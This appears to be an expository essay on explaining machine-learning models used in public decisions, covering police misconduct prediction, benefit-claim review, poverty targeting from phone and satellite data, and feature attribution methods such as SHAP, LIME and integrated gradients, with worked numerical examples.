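# Explaining Learned Models in High-Stakes Public Decisions

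## Named metrics, learned models and public decisions

Public bodies use models trained on past records to decide which cases an official should look at first, such as which benefit claims to review, which child-welfare reports to follow up, or which police officers to send for extra training. Explaining such a model means describing how it gets from the facts on file to its output, in terms the person asking can use. Officials, auditors and courts mostly reason in named metrics, which are quantities with an agreed everyday or professional meaning, such as household income or number of past referrals. A learned model can use any combination of inputs that helps it predict, and many of those combinations have no name.

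In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) compare two features that a police early-warning system might use. Such a system scores officers on their risk of misconduct so that the department can step in beforehand. A senior officer who has to approve the system can interpret "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but can do very little with "positive first principal component of arrest data". A principal component is a weighted sum of many columns of data, with the weights chosen so that the sum varies as much as possible from one record to the next. It may predict misconduct quite well, but a supervisor cannot ask an officer about it or find it in a complaint file.

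### How a record becomes a flag

A model here is a formula or procedure that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a number. A feature may be a named metric or something an analyst has computed from several metrics, like the principal component above, so features can be hard to understand before any learning has happened. *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (Carton, Helsby and colleagues, 2016) describes an early-warning model with 432 features, built for the police in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. Many features were plain counts of arrests or citations. Others compared an officer's counts with the average for the same division and beat, or detected a sudden rise in arrests over six months.

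Training sets a model's internal numbers using past cases with recorded outcomes. *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) describes a model of the Chicago police that uses up to five years of each officer's history as features. The main outcome was whether, in the following two years, the officer received a complaint of on-duty misconduct that investigators later upheld. The software builds decision trees, which are chains of yes/no questions, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers chose the records and the outcome, but training determined which patterns count as risky. To test the result, they scored each officer with models trained without that officer's records.

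A score is the number a model produces, often an estimate of how likely the outcome is. A threshold is the score at which somebody acts, and people often set it according to how many cases they can handle. In a police project described in *Aequitas* (2018), which presents a toolkit for auditing models for bias, the department could offer training or counselling to 10% of its force. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention a mental health team that could reach only 200 people at a time and housing inspectors who could visit around 300 buildings a month. Whether a case is flagged therefore depends partly on staffing. The same building with the same score might not be flagged in a month when two inspectors are on leave, and an explanation of the model alone would not show why.

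Before the learned model, Charlotte-Mecklenburg's warning system ran entirely on named metrics. It flagged an officer after, for example, three uses of force within 90 days. Anyone could explain such a flag in a sentence, but Carton and colleagues list three faults in the system. It applied the same limits to a midnight shift in a high-crime area as to a morning shift in the business district, officers could stay under a limit by changing their behaviour or their reporting, and a yes/no flag did not rank officers. Their replacement was a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees (50 in this case). In tests on past data, it flagged 48 officers who went on to have an adverse event, such as an unjustified use of force or a preventable accident, compared with 43 for the old rules. It wrongly flagged 427 officers, compared with 624 for the old rules.

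That is a real improvement, though about nine in ten of the officers it flagged still had no adverse event in the period tested. In Chicago, the gain from using a learned model also looks moderate. Stoddard and colleagues compared their model with a ranking by a single named metric, the number of complaints in the past two years. When each method flagged 5% of officers, the complaint count identified about a quarter fewer of those who later had on-duty misconduct. A department that gives up the one-sentence explanation gets better predictions in return, and it can measure how much better they are.

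Benefit agencies work in much the same way. The Guardian graphic *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the steps at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry. Software searches historical claims for patterns associated with fraud or error, the resulting model scores new claims, and a person reviews those with high scores. The outcome of the review then goes back into the data, so later training relies partly on claims that earlier scores selected. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a government record, describes one such model, which assesses requests for early payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, before the money goes out.

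The department is now extending the approach. In November 2026 it was testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, a minister had told the House of Commons in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true, because a score that prompts a review is neither a fraud referral nor a decision about the award. The selection and any change to the award still need separate explanations. An official who changes an award can normally point to something in the claim, such as undeclared earnings. Why that claim was selected for review and another was not is a question about the model,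 and it arises even when the review finds nothing wrong.

### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

An agency can explain a model's decisions in two broad ways. It can use a readable model, simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output. The usual example is a points scorecard, where an official adds up the points to get the score, and the sum also serves as the explanation. Or the agency can use whatever model predicts best and apply a separate method afterwards to produce a post-hoc explanation. Some post-hoc methods give each feature a share of the score (feature attribution). Others search for changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision (counterfactual explanation).

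Carton and colleagues needed a post-hoc method because a random forest does not show whether a feature raises or lowers scores. They generated 100,000 artificial officers with random feature values, scored them with the model, sorted them into 50 groups by one feature, and averaged the scores in each group. When they grouped officers by the number of times they had used force in traffic stops over 15 years, the average score jumped at around seven. A police chief can understand this result, but most of the artificial officers are unrealistic, because random draws produce combinations of rank, height, beat and record that no real force contains. The average also does not show whether the jump is the same for rookies and veterans.

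A readable model avoids this problem because it needs no separate explanation that could differ from the model itself. But a person can follow a scorecard whose points were derived from bad data. The features also have to be readable, as well as the arithmetic. If each line of a scorecard were a principal component, a person could easily add up the points but couldn't understand what they meant.

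### Who asks for an explanation, and why

Amarasinghe and colleagues distinguish four groups connected to a public-sector model: the developers who build it, the senior decision-makers and regulators who approve or audit it, the officials who act on its output or override it (hereafter "caseworkers"), and the people affected by the resulting decisions. They also set out five uses of explanation. They based the scheme on their experience of more than a hundred projects rather than a survey of users, but it is concrete enough to check against cases.

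- Developers use explanations to find mistakes. Police investigators may rule an incident unjustified long after it took place. If that ruling slips into the training data, the model relies on information that it will not have in real use. An explanation that puts the case-status field near the top of the list gives the error away.
- Decision-makers and regulators use them to judge whether the model is reasonable overall, and so whether to adopt it. They need to know which factors generally raise or lower a score.
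- Caseworkers use them to decide whether to trust one particular score. Suppose 5% of homes contain lead hazards and a model is right about 30% of the homes it picks. That is six times better than inspecting at random, and still wrong 70% of the time. A good explanation would help inspectors to spot the bad picks.
- Caseworkers also use them to choose what to do. A student at risk of not graduating may be struggling with one course, or may be the target of bullying, and the remedies have little in common. The authors warn that explanations are not truly causal, so a feature that raises the score need not be the thing to fix.
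- Affected people use them for what the authors call recourse.

The last heading covers two distinct activities. Recourse, in the strict sense, means steps a person can take to get a better decision in future, so the explanation must name something the person can change, such as their debt rather than their age. Contestability means being able to show that a past decision was wrong and should be revoked. This requires the facts and reasons behind the decision, changeable or not, because any of them might be false. Contestability has legal significance in public benefits, where *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) treats explanations as legal instruments that must support review and appeal as well as understanding.

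One explanation rarely serves all of these uses. A developer looking for leaked data wants the full list of features, even if some are principal components. A caseworker with many files to review wants a few lines about the case at hand, in words that match the file. A regulator wants to know how the model behaves in general, which no single case can show. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes the same split in medicine, where clinicians inspect each feature's contribution, patients need an accessible account that does not alarm them, and data scientists study how the model behaves.

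*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that their interests can also conflict. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, for example, an officer with a high score has a fair claim to know what produced it, but the police department had already seen that visible limits invite gaming. Carton and colleagues planned a dashboard that would show which features were most important in general without showing officers how to avoid a flag. That may satisfy a police chief, but it gives the individual officer much less to dispute.

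Matching one type of explanation to each job title probably does not go far enough. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took on different roles at different times, including roles other than their own, and needed explanations of the whole model as well as of single cases. Writing for a particular audience is also hard. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes an experiment in which developers received a trained model for an eye disease and a written policy on explanations. They had to produce a handbook for nurses and volunteers and a handout for patients, and they struggled to make their explanations meaningful to these readers.

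### A worked example

The difference between two accounts of the same decision is easiest to see in a case small enough to compute by hand. The agency and both models here are invented. The agency reviews every benefit claim that scores 60 or more, and it uses two facts about each claimant. A is 1 if the claimant has an irregular income and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the claimant has recently changed address and 0 otherwise. The agency could use a scorecard:

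score = 10 + 40A + 30B

Or it could use a learned model:

score = 10 + 20A + 10B + 40 × max(0, A + B − 1)

The last term uses the larger of 0 and A + B − 1. It equals 40 when both facts hold and 0 otherwise.

| Claimant | Scorecard | Learned model | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | No |
| Irregular income only (A) | 50 | 30 | No |
| Change of address only (B) | 40 | 20 | No |
| Both | 80 | 80 | Yes |

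The two models flag the same people, so an auditor who had only the list of reviewed claims could not tell which one the agency was using. Suppose a claimant with irregular income and a change of address asks why the agency picked her claim. Under the scorecard, she starts with 10 points and gets 40 for irregular income and 30 for the change of address, so income is the main factor and the one to cite first. Under the learned model, irregular income adds 20 points and the change of address adds 10, but the largest item, another 40 points, comes from the two together.

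This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A change of address always adds 30 points in the scorecard, but in the learned model it adds 10 for someone with a steady income and 50 for someone without one. The extra term has an obvious name here, "both at once", but training on hundreds of features produces many such internal quantities without labelling any of them.

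Agencies do face choices of this kind, because several models often predict about equally well while working differently (model multiplicity). Stoddard and colleagues caution that which features look important depends heavily on the model selected. The agreement in the table also depends on the threshold. If the agency hired more reviewers and lowered the threshold to 50, the scorecard would send every claimant with an irregular income to review, while the learned model would still select only those who had also moved.

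## Why learned representations do not match named metrics

In the invented example, the model received two ready-made facts about each claimant: whether they had an irregular income (A) and whether they had recently changed address (B). Real case files contain payments, dates, forms and gaps, which software has to turn into numbers before a model can use them. The model then computes further numbers, called a learned representation, and calculates the score from those. Each step can lose information that an official would recognise in the file, even when the prediction improves.

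### From the file to the features

Suppose the agency holds six months of earnings for one claimant: £400, £1,600, a blank, £400, £1,600 and £1,000. A caseworker would notice the blank and ask about it. Many models cannot accept a blank, so the software fills it in (imputation), often with the average of the other months, which here is £1,000. The data now show £1,000 for that month, whether the claimant earned nothing or her employer forgot to report her pay.

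Next the software reduces the six months to one number. A common measure of irregularity is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a month's pay and the average. It is £490 with the blank filled in, £537 if the analyst leaves that month out, and £616 if the true figure was zero. Suppose the agency sets A to 1 above £500, and the claimant has also moved house, so B is 1. With the filled-in month, A is 0 and the learned model gives her a score of 20. In either of the other cases, A is 1 and she scores 80, above the review threshold of 60. The handling of the blank therefore determines whether she is reviewed, though nobody would list it among the reasons for a review.

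Aggregation over time also discards the order of events. A claimant who earned £510 a month for three months and £1,490 a month for the next three has the same average and standard deviation (£490). She may have found a better job, which would be obvious from her payslips.

If the agency records irregularity as a number rather than a yes/no fact, the software will often rescale it so that features measured in pounds and months have comparable ranges. It subtracts the average for all claimants and divides by their standard deviation. If those are £290 and £100, then £490 becomes 2.0. The result depends partly on other people, so if next year's average is £340 and the standard deviation is unchanged, identical earnings give 1.5. Rescaling does little lasting harm, because anyone who has kept the average and standard deviation can reverse it.

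Compression is harder to reverse. Suppose an analyst replaces three rescaled columns with one principal component:

component = 0.6 × pay irregularity + 0.64 × number of recent addresses − 0.48 × time in current job

The claimant's values of 2.0 for pay irregularity, 1.0 for addresses and −0.5 for time in the job give a component value of 2.08. Another claimant with average pay irregularity (0), more addresses (2.5) and less time in the job (−1.0) also gets 2.08. A model that receives only the component produces the same output for both claimants, and an explanation that starts from the component is also the same for both.

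An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent something complicated, such as a photograph or a page of text. An analyst can at least read off the weights in a component, but the numbers in an embedding come out of several layers of computation. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) reduced satellite images of nearly 14,000 small administrative units in Sri Lanka to 128 numbers each. None of the 128 numbers stands for roofs or roads the way a census column does.

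### Inside a neural network

A neural network combines its inputs in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights set in training, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total, often replacing negative totals with zero. The running example's term max(0, A + B − 1) is such a unit, with weights of 1 and a constant of −1. Its total is −1 when neither fact holds, 0 when one does and 1 when both do, so the unit is active only for claimants with both. The agency's files have a field for income and a field for address, but no metric for the two together. A manager could call the combination "unsettled circumstances", but the phrase would have no agreed definition and wouldn't appear in any file.

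Even "both at once" no longer describes the unit when the inputs are graded from 0 to 1. A claimant with A = 1 and B = 0.3 and a claimant with 0.65 on each both give the unit a value of 0.3. In a larger network, units in the next layer mix that 0.3 with hundreds of similar values.

Nor is this the only unit that could produce the agency's scores. Another network might compute:

score = −30 + 60A + 50B + 40 × max(0, 1 − A − B)

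With yes/no facts, this network gives the same outputs as the original: 10 for neither fact, 30 for A only, 20 for B only and 80 for both. But its internal unit is active only when *neither* fact holds. An auditor would therefore find a unit for "both" in the original and a unit for "neither" in this one, although the two networks agree on every claimant. Any name an auditor gives to an internal unit describes one trained model, and retraining may produce a different unit in its place.

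Units also often do not match concepts one to one. Take two concepts, P and Q, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let one unit hold P + Q and another hold P − Q. Both units respond to both concepts. Someone who knows the arrangement can recover P as half the sum of the two units and Q as half the difference, but cannot always recover them from one unit alone. Networks can also represent more concepts than they have units, because concepts that rarely occur together can share units without causing many errors. Methods for recovering concepts from such mixtures have had only partial success.

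### Correlated inputs and proxies

Models without hidden layers have a related problem when their inputs overlap. Suppose that, in the agency's past records, the people with irregular incomes (A) were exactly those who had moved (B). Then three formulas fit the records equally well: 10 + 70A, 10 + 70B, and 10 + 35A + 35B. A new claimant has an irregular income but has not moved. Her scores under the three formulas are 80, 10 and 45, so her claim goes to review only under the first. The records gave the agency no basis for choosing a formula, and its choice of software may have determined which one it used by default. Real correlations are weaker, but hundreds of overlapping features produce many near-ties, which are one source of the model multiplicity described earlier.

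Some features are proxies, meaning they predict an outcome only because they are correlated with something else. Moving house, for example, may go along with insecure work or the end of a relationship, and those may lead to out-of-date details on a benefit claim. The move itself is not evidence that the claim is wrong, but the agency records it, so the model gives it weight and any explanation of the score will name it. The circumstance that makes the move predictive may appear nowhere in the data. Similarly, deleting a sensitive field such as ethnicity does not remove the information if address and surname stay in, because they can act as proxies for it.

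### When the features are already in plain words

Features can confuse people even when a model uses no components, embeddings or neural networks. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes one such model in child welfare. It gave screeners, who decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse, a risk score from 1 to 20 to consider alongside the file. The model was a lasso regression, a weighted sum fitted by a method that tends to set the weights of less useful features to zero. People had chosen its more than 400 features by hand and described them in English. In user studies, most of the screeners' confusion and distrust still came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation.

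Wording was part of the trouble. A linear model needs numbers, so software splits a category into a separate yes/no column for each value (one-hot encoding). Screeners then had to interpret lines such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", when they preferred "the child has no siblings".

Better wording could not make every feature understandable. Some screeners could not see how a family's receipt of food aid related to the risk to a child. One expert noticed that two parents' missing dates of birth lowered the score, "which I can't imagine is protective". Perhaps the dates are missing mostly where the agency has had little contact with the family, in which case the feature would be a proxy for having few records. This is a guess, and the feature's weight in the model is the same whether or not it is right.

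Zytek and colleagues conclude that "interpretable" covers too many things and split it into separate properties. Several of their examples come from an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed.

| Property | What it requires | Example | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | Horsepower | The model |
| Model-compatible | Has a format the model accepts | A category coded as numbers | The model |
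| Model-ready | Has the exact form used in training | Rescaled horsepower | The model |
| Readable | Uses words or codes the reader knows | "Mother is missing date of birth" instead of "M_miss_DOB" | People |
| Human-worded | Uses the reader's natural phrasing | "The child has no siblings" | People |
| Understandable | Refers to a real quantity the reader can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity | People |
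| Meaningful | Gives the reader reason to think it bears on the outcome | Horsepower, but not the car's colour | Both |
| Abstract concept | Combines measurements into a familiar idea, usually by an expert's formula | "Participation" in an online course | Both |
| Trackable | Links back to the raw data | Average heart rate shown with the original trace | Both |
| Simulatable | Lets the reader recompute the value | Total miles travelled per year | Both |

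A few of these properties depend on others. For example, a human-worded feature is always readable, and a simulatable one is always trackable. Otherwise, a feature can have one property without another. The component with a value of 2.08 may be predictive and model-ready but have none of the properties that help people interpret it. The missing dates of birth are readable and understandable, but not meaningful to the screener who has to act on them.

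The list comes from five of the researchers' own projects, in fields including heart surgery and satellite monitoring, and they do not present it as complete. They had little earlier work to check it against. Of 106 papers they found that mentioned interpretable features, only 30 offered a definition and only one measured interpretability through tests with users.

They advise translating features back before showing them to anyone. Software can reverse the rescaling, mark filled-in values, group ages into infants, toddlers and teenagers, and combine different kinds of abuse referral into one total. The right translation depends on the reader. Totals could spare screeners an overload of detail, while the surgical team often found the original pulse trace more useful than its average. Translation can also hide what the model did. If the model weights physical-abuse referrals three times as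 heavily as emotional-abuse referrals, two families with five referrals each can get quite different scores, and a screener who sees only the totals will not know why.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy, where an agency or its supplier withholds the model. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch of scale, because a model optimised over a very large number of dimensions does not work in steps of a size that people can reason with. An agency can end the secrecy by publishing the model and can hire someone to read the code, but neither measure makes the P + Q unit easier to name.

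Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt Burrell's scheme. They point out that secrecy and the need for expertise are common in decisions made without any algorithm, and they identify two properties that set machine learning apart. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that a person cannot follow them. Their minimum test of understanding is whether someone can work through in their head how inputs become outputs, at least for some of the inputs. Four mathematical properties affect this:

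- Linearity means that a given change in an input always changes the output by the same amount. The scorecard has this property, and the learned model in the running example does not.
- Monotonicity means that raising an input always moves the output in the same direction, if at all.
- Continuity means that a small change in an input never causes a sudden jump. A rule that sets A to 1 above £500 breaks it.
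- Dimensionality is the number of variables. People can plot two or three, but not 400.

A model is *nonintuitive* when a person can see which relationship it uses but cannot tell a sensible story about why that relationship exists. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which a marketer chooses which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. The rule is clear but baffling. Selbst and Barocas avoid "counterintuitive" because it suggests a result opposite to what one expected, and here people have no expectation. The missing dates of birth are nonintuitive in this sense, because a screener can see the feature and the direction of its effect but has no way to judge whether it should count.

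An official needs a usable description of a model's rules when the model is inscrutable, and the reasons for those rules when it is nonintuitive. Selbst and Barocas look for those reasons in records of how the model was developed, including the options its developers rejected. They are sceptical of the common proposal to allow only causal relationships, because the causes of human behaviour are also complex and a carefully established cause can seem just as odd as a correlation. An agency could use only features with an obvious connection to the outcome, but it would then lose the unexpected patterns that are often the reason for using machine learning. Whether a public body may act on a pattern that holds up in the data but that nobody can explain depends partly on what it owes people, which accuracy figures do not measure.

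The official and the model may also both be wrong. A framework that Kayande and colleagues proposed for decision-support software in 2009 covers this possibility, and *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The paper compares the AI model, the user's mental model and the reality of the field, any two of which may fail to match. It also separates the technical question of whether anyone can trace an output from the social question of whether a particular person can make sense of it. In the earnings example, a caseworker may understand that A is 0 because the standard deviation is £490. But if the claimant really earned nothing in the blank month, the explanation has led the caseworker to accept a mistake.

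Selbst and Barocas mostly set aside features that a model learns and that have no equivalent in human thought. They reasoned that models used for decisions such as credit generally relied on features that experts made by hand, such as length of employment. Governments have since distributed aid using models that fit this assumption much less well.

### Aid targeting from phone and satellite data

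Many poorer countries have no reliable income records for most of their people. The usual substitute is a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's consumption from things an interviewer can ask about or see, such as the number of rooms or the roofing material. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests to target social programmes. The weights are estimated statistically, but the inputs are named metrics, and a household can show that an entry is wrong.

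Togo had no register of this kind when the pandemic arrived in 2020, and no time to build one. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the country's Novissi programme chose rural recipients instead. To help find the 100 poorest cantons (the smallest administrative areas), the programme averaged existing estimates of relative wealth for every 2.4 km square of the country, which other researchers had produced by applying machine learning to satellite images. Within those cantons, it used a second model to rank mobile subscribers by predicted poverty, and had money for the poorest 29%. Aiken and colleagues surveyed 8,915 subscribers by phone and trained this model to predict their poverty from between 857 and 1,042 features of their phone use, including the variety of their contacts, how widely they moved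 between phone masts, and the share of calls they made in each of 40 prefectures.

That survey used a means test to measure poverty, because asking about consumption by phone was not feasible. The test accounted for about 48% of the variation in consumption in national data, so the phone score predicts an estimate of consumption. Much of the score's accuracy comes from location. Predictions based only on where people made their calls had a correlation of 0.35 with the means test, compared with 0.41 when all the features were used. A woman who is turned down could dispute a statement about her roof, but it is hard to see how she could dispute the percentage of her calls that went through masts in a particular prefecture.

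For the rural programme, the phone model was better than the other options the government had. It missed 53% of the poorest 29%, while ranking people by a single named metric, their spending on calls and texts, missed 68%. Targeting by area also did worse than the model. The model's advantage was less clear in a simulated national programme. There it missed 50% of the poorest, while paying agricultural workers, a rule an official could explain in one sentence, missed 48%.

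Methods that rely on household surveys do better still. The table reports AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor household (or person) as poorer than a randomly chosen non-poor one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An asset index summarises a household's possessions in one number, usually a principal component.

| Setting | Phone model | Asset index | Means test |
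|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, simulated national programme | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Southern Bangladesh | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Afghanistan, ultra-poor households | 0.68 | 0.73 | Not reported |

The Afghan figures come from a review, *Poverty Mapping* (2026), which also reports that combining phone and survey data raised the AUC to 0.78. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared a phone model using 1,578 features with a means test using 45 named household characteristics in Bangladesh. The means test identified 52% of roughly the poorest fifth of households, the phone model identified 32%, and random selection would have identified 21%. Adding the phone data to the means test generally brought no improvement.

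The case for phone data therefore rests mainly on speed and cost. Once the model exists, scoring another household costs almost nothing, whereas a means test cost $1.25 per household in Bangladesh and typically costs about $4. After counting these costs, Aiken and colleagues found that the means test did clearly better in Bangladesh and the phone method did slightly better in Togo. They estimate that phone targeting would do the most good in up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, chiefly those with small budgets and many people to screen. Their calculation does not include the value of giving applicants a reason they can check.

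Missing data matter here as much as in the benefit office. The Bangladesh comparison ranked households without usable phone records, about 6% of the total, last for aid. That rule may have done limited harm, because households without phones there were no poorer on average than the rest. In Togo's national survey, households that gave no phone number lived on $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one, so the same rule would rank many of the poorest last.

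*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) used about 2,000 phone features from Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. Correlations between predicted and actual values ran from 0.20 to 0.59 for an index of assets, from 0.09 to 0.54 for consumption, and from −0.01 to 0.03 for income. The income correlations are close to zero, so an official who takes a high poverty score to mean a low income is making a mistake. Accuracy was also lower within towns alone or the countryside alone, so the national models' predictions partly reflect the difference between the two.

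Satellite maps can still help where surveys are sparse. In Nigeria, *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* reports that machine-learned maps targeted aid better than the main survey benchmark at every geographic level below the state. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues combined phone records, satellite measurements and the 128-number image embeddings. Their best model found 83% of the poorest quarter of areas, compared with 45% for a ranking by night-time brightness.

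"Poorest" in that result refers to the first principal component of a set of census variables. The model learned to recognise areas where this component was below −3, a cut-off that corresponds to no official poverty line. Algama and colleagues compared the component with an estimate of consumption poverty for 331 larger divisions. The component missed 8 of the 25 poorest, even though the estimate draws partly on the same census, and this mismatch is separate from any error by the model. The image embeddings pose a more basic problem because the project's records do not show what the network that produced them was trained to predict.

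## Feature attribution: dividing a score among its inputs

Even when every feature is a plain fact, an official may want to know how much each one contributed to a score. The scorecard in the running example shows this directly because it gives each fact its own points. Under the learned model, however, a claimant with an irregular income (A) and a recent change of address (B) gets 80 points, and 40 of them come from the interaction between the two facts, so they do not belong to either one. Feature attribution methods use a rule to divide such points among the features. The best-known rule is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

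### The Shapley formula

SHAP uses a formula from 1950s game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the score is the winnings. For a model with d features, the share of feature j is:

share of j = sum over all groups S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

- S is any group of features that leaves out j, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in it.
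- v(S) is the average score when the features in S keep the claimant's values and the others vary as they do in some comparison population.
- v(S and j) − v(S) is the change in that average when j takes the claimant's value too.
- The part with factorials (3! means 3 × 2 × 1) is a weight. Imagine fixing the features at the claimant's values one at a time, in random order. The weight is the probability that the features fixed before j are exactly those in S. With two features, each possible group has a weight of 1/2. With three, the weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

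Feature j's share is therefore the average change from fixing j, over every possible order of fixing the features. The order matters when features interact, because the effect of fixing one then depends on which others are already fixed.

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with three properties. The shares and the average score add up to the claimant's actual score. A feature that is absent from the record gets a share of zero. And if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are included, its share does not fall. Extending a 1985 result in game theory, they proved that no other way of writing a score as a sum of shares has all three properties. But the proof assumes that v has already been chosen, so it does not settle which comparison population to use or how to treat features that tend to occur together.

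The number of groups doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features. So software usually estimates the shares from a sample of groups, or uses shortcuts that work for one type of model.

### The claimant's shares

Suppose A and B each hold, independently, for half the comparison population. The four combinations are then equally common, and the model's average score is 35. Fixing A raises the average to 55, fixing B raises it to 50, and fixing both raises it to 80. A adds 20 if it comes first (55 − 35) and 30 if it comes second (80 − 50), so its share is the average, 25. B adds 15 or 25, so its share is 20. The average score and the two shares add up to the full score, 35 + 25 + 20 = 80. Irregular income (A) has the larger share, so it is the leading reason.

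Now suppose A holds for 80% of the population and B for 20%. The average score is 34.4, fixing A gives 40, and fixing B gives 68. A adds 5.6 or 12, so its share is 8.8, while B adds 33.6 or 40, so its share is 36.8. The claimant, the model and the score of 80 have not changed, but the leading reason is now her change of address.

| Comparison group | Average score (learned model) | Share of A | Share of B | Scorecard's shares of A and B |
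|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with neither fact | 10 | 40 | 30 | 40 and 30 |
| Each fact holds for half | 35 | 25 | 20 | 20 and 15 |
| A holds for 80%, B for 20% | 34.4 | 8.8 | 36.8 | 8 and 24 |

The last column shows that the leading reason changes for the scorecard too, so the learned model's complexity is not the cause. A SHAP share depends partly on how much a fact sets the claimant apart from the comparison group. If most people in that group have irregular incomes, having one does little to explain her unusually high score. The share is a sensible way to explain why she scored higher than other people, but a poor guide to how the model uses irregular income. Two agencies might cite different leading reasons, both correctly calculated, if one compared her with all working-age adults and the other with existing claimants.

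The top row has a different problem, which is that both models give the same shares, 40 and 30, when measured against a person with neither fact, even though they give different scores to people with only one of the facts. Apart from the starting score of 10, all a reader can learn about other people from the shares is that someone with only irregular income scores 10 more than someone with only a change of address.

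So far A and B have been independent. In the earlier records, however, the people with irregular incomes were exactly those who had moved. Suppose half the population has both facts and the model is 10 + 70A. If the software mixes values of A and B freely when it averages, A gets a share of 35 and B gets 0. These shares match the formula, but computing them involves scoring people with one fact and not the other, and the records contain no such people. The software could instead average only over people who share the claimant's fixed values. Fixing B then fixes A as well, so each gets 17.5, although the model never uses B. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in this second way, then assume independent features to simplify the computation, which amounts to mixing the values freely.

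### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, an earlier method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one record. It takes the model, the record, a way of switching features "off", and a rule that gives more weight to variants close to the original. The software scores many variants and fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores, usually with a penalty for using many features. The feature weights in that sum are the explanation. In the running example, suppose the claimant's own record counts four times, each variant with one fact removed counts twice, and the variant with neither fact counts once. With no penalty, the fitted weights are 46.7 for A and 36.7 for B. The formula gives her a score of 75.6 instead of 80 because a plain sum cannot reproduce the interaction. Lundberg and Lee showed that one way of weighting the variants makes the fit return the Shapley shares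 exactly, but LIME's usual choices do not.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for neural networks. It takes the network, the record and a baseline record, such as a black image or a claimant with neither fact. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the record, typically in 20 to 300 steps, and at each step measures how steeply the score responds to each feature. It then multiplies each feature's average slope by its total change from baseline to record to get that feature's share. The shares add up to the difference between the record's score and the baseline's. The method does not work on an ordinary decision tree, because the tree's score moves in jumps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

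For the claimant with both facts, the extra term in the learned model is inactive for the first half of the line and active for the second. A gets 20 plus half of 40, and B gets 10 plus half of 40, giving the same 40 and 30 as SHAP. The two methods no longer match when the inputs can take values between 0 and 1. A claimant with A = 1 and B = 0.3 scores 45, which is 35 more than the baseline. Integrated gradients divides the 35 into 29.2 for A and 5.8 for B, while the Shapley formula with the same baseline divides it into 26 and 9.

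Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker case, in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while the Shapley formula splits it equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They had defended integrated gradients partly by arguing that it was the only method of its class to meet certain requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves replacements. Even a sound proof does not help an agency much, because the agency would still have to decide which requirements suit a letter to a claimant.

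### Disagreement on real data

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, applied four methods to the same model and the same person's record, taken from a standard dataset for predicting income. The model was a set of boosted decision trees with 12 inputs. Two of the methods were versions of SHAP, one was LIME, and one derived importance from counterfactual explanations. SHAP for trees gave a large share to the first input, while the counterfactual method gave the most importance to the ninth.

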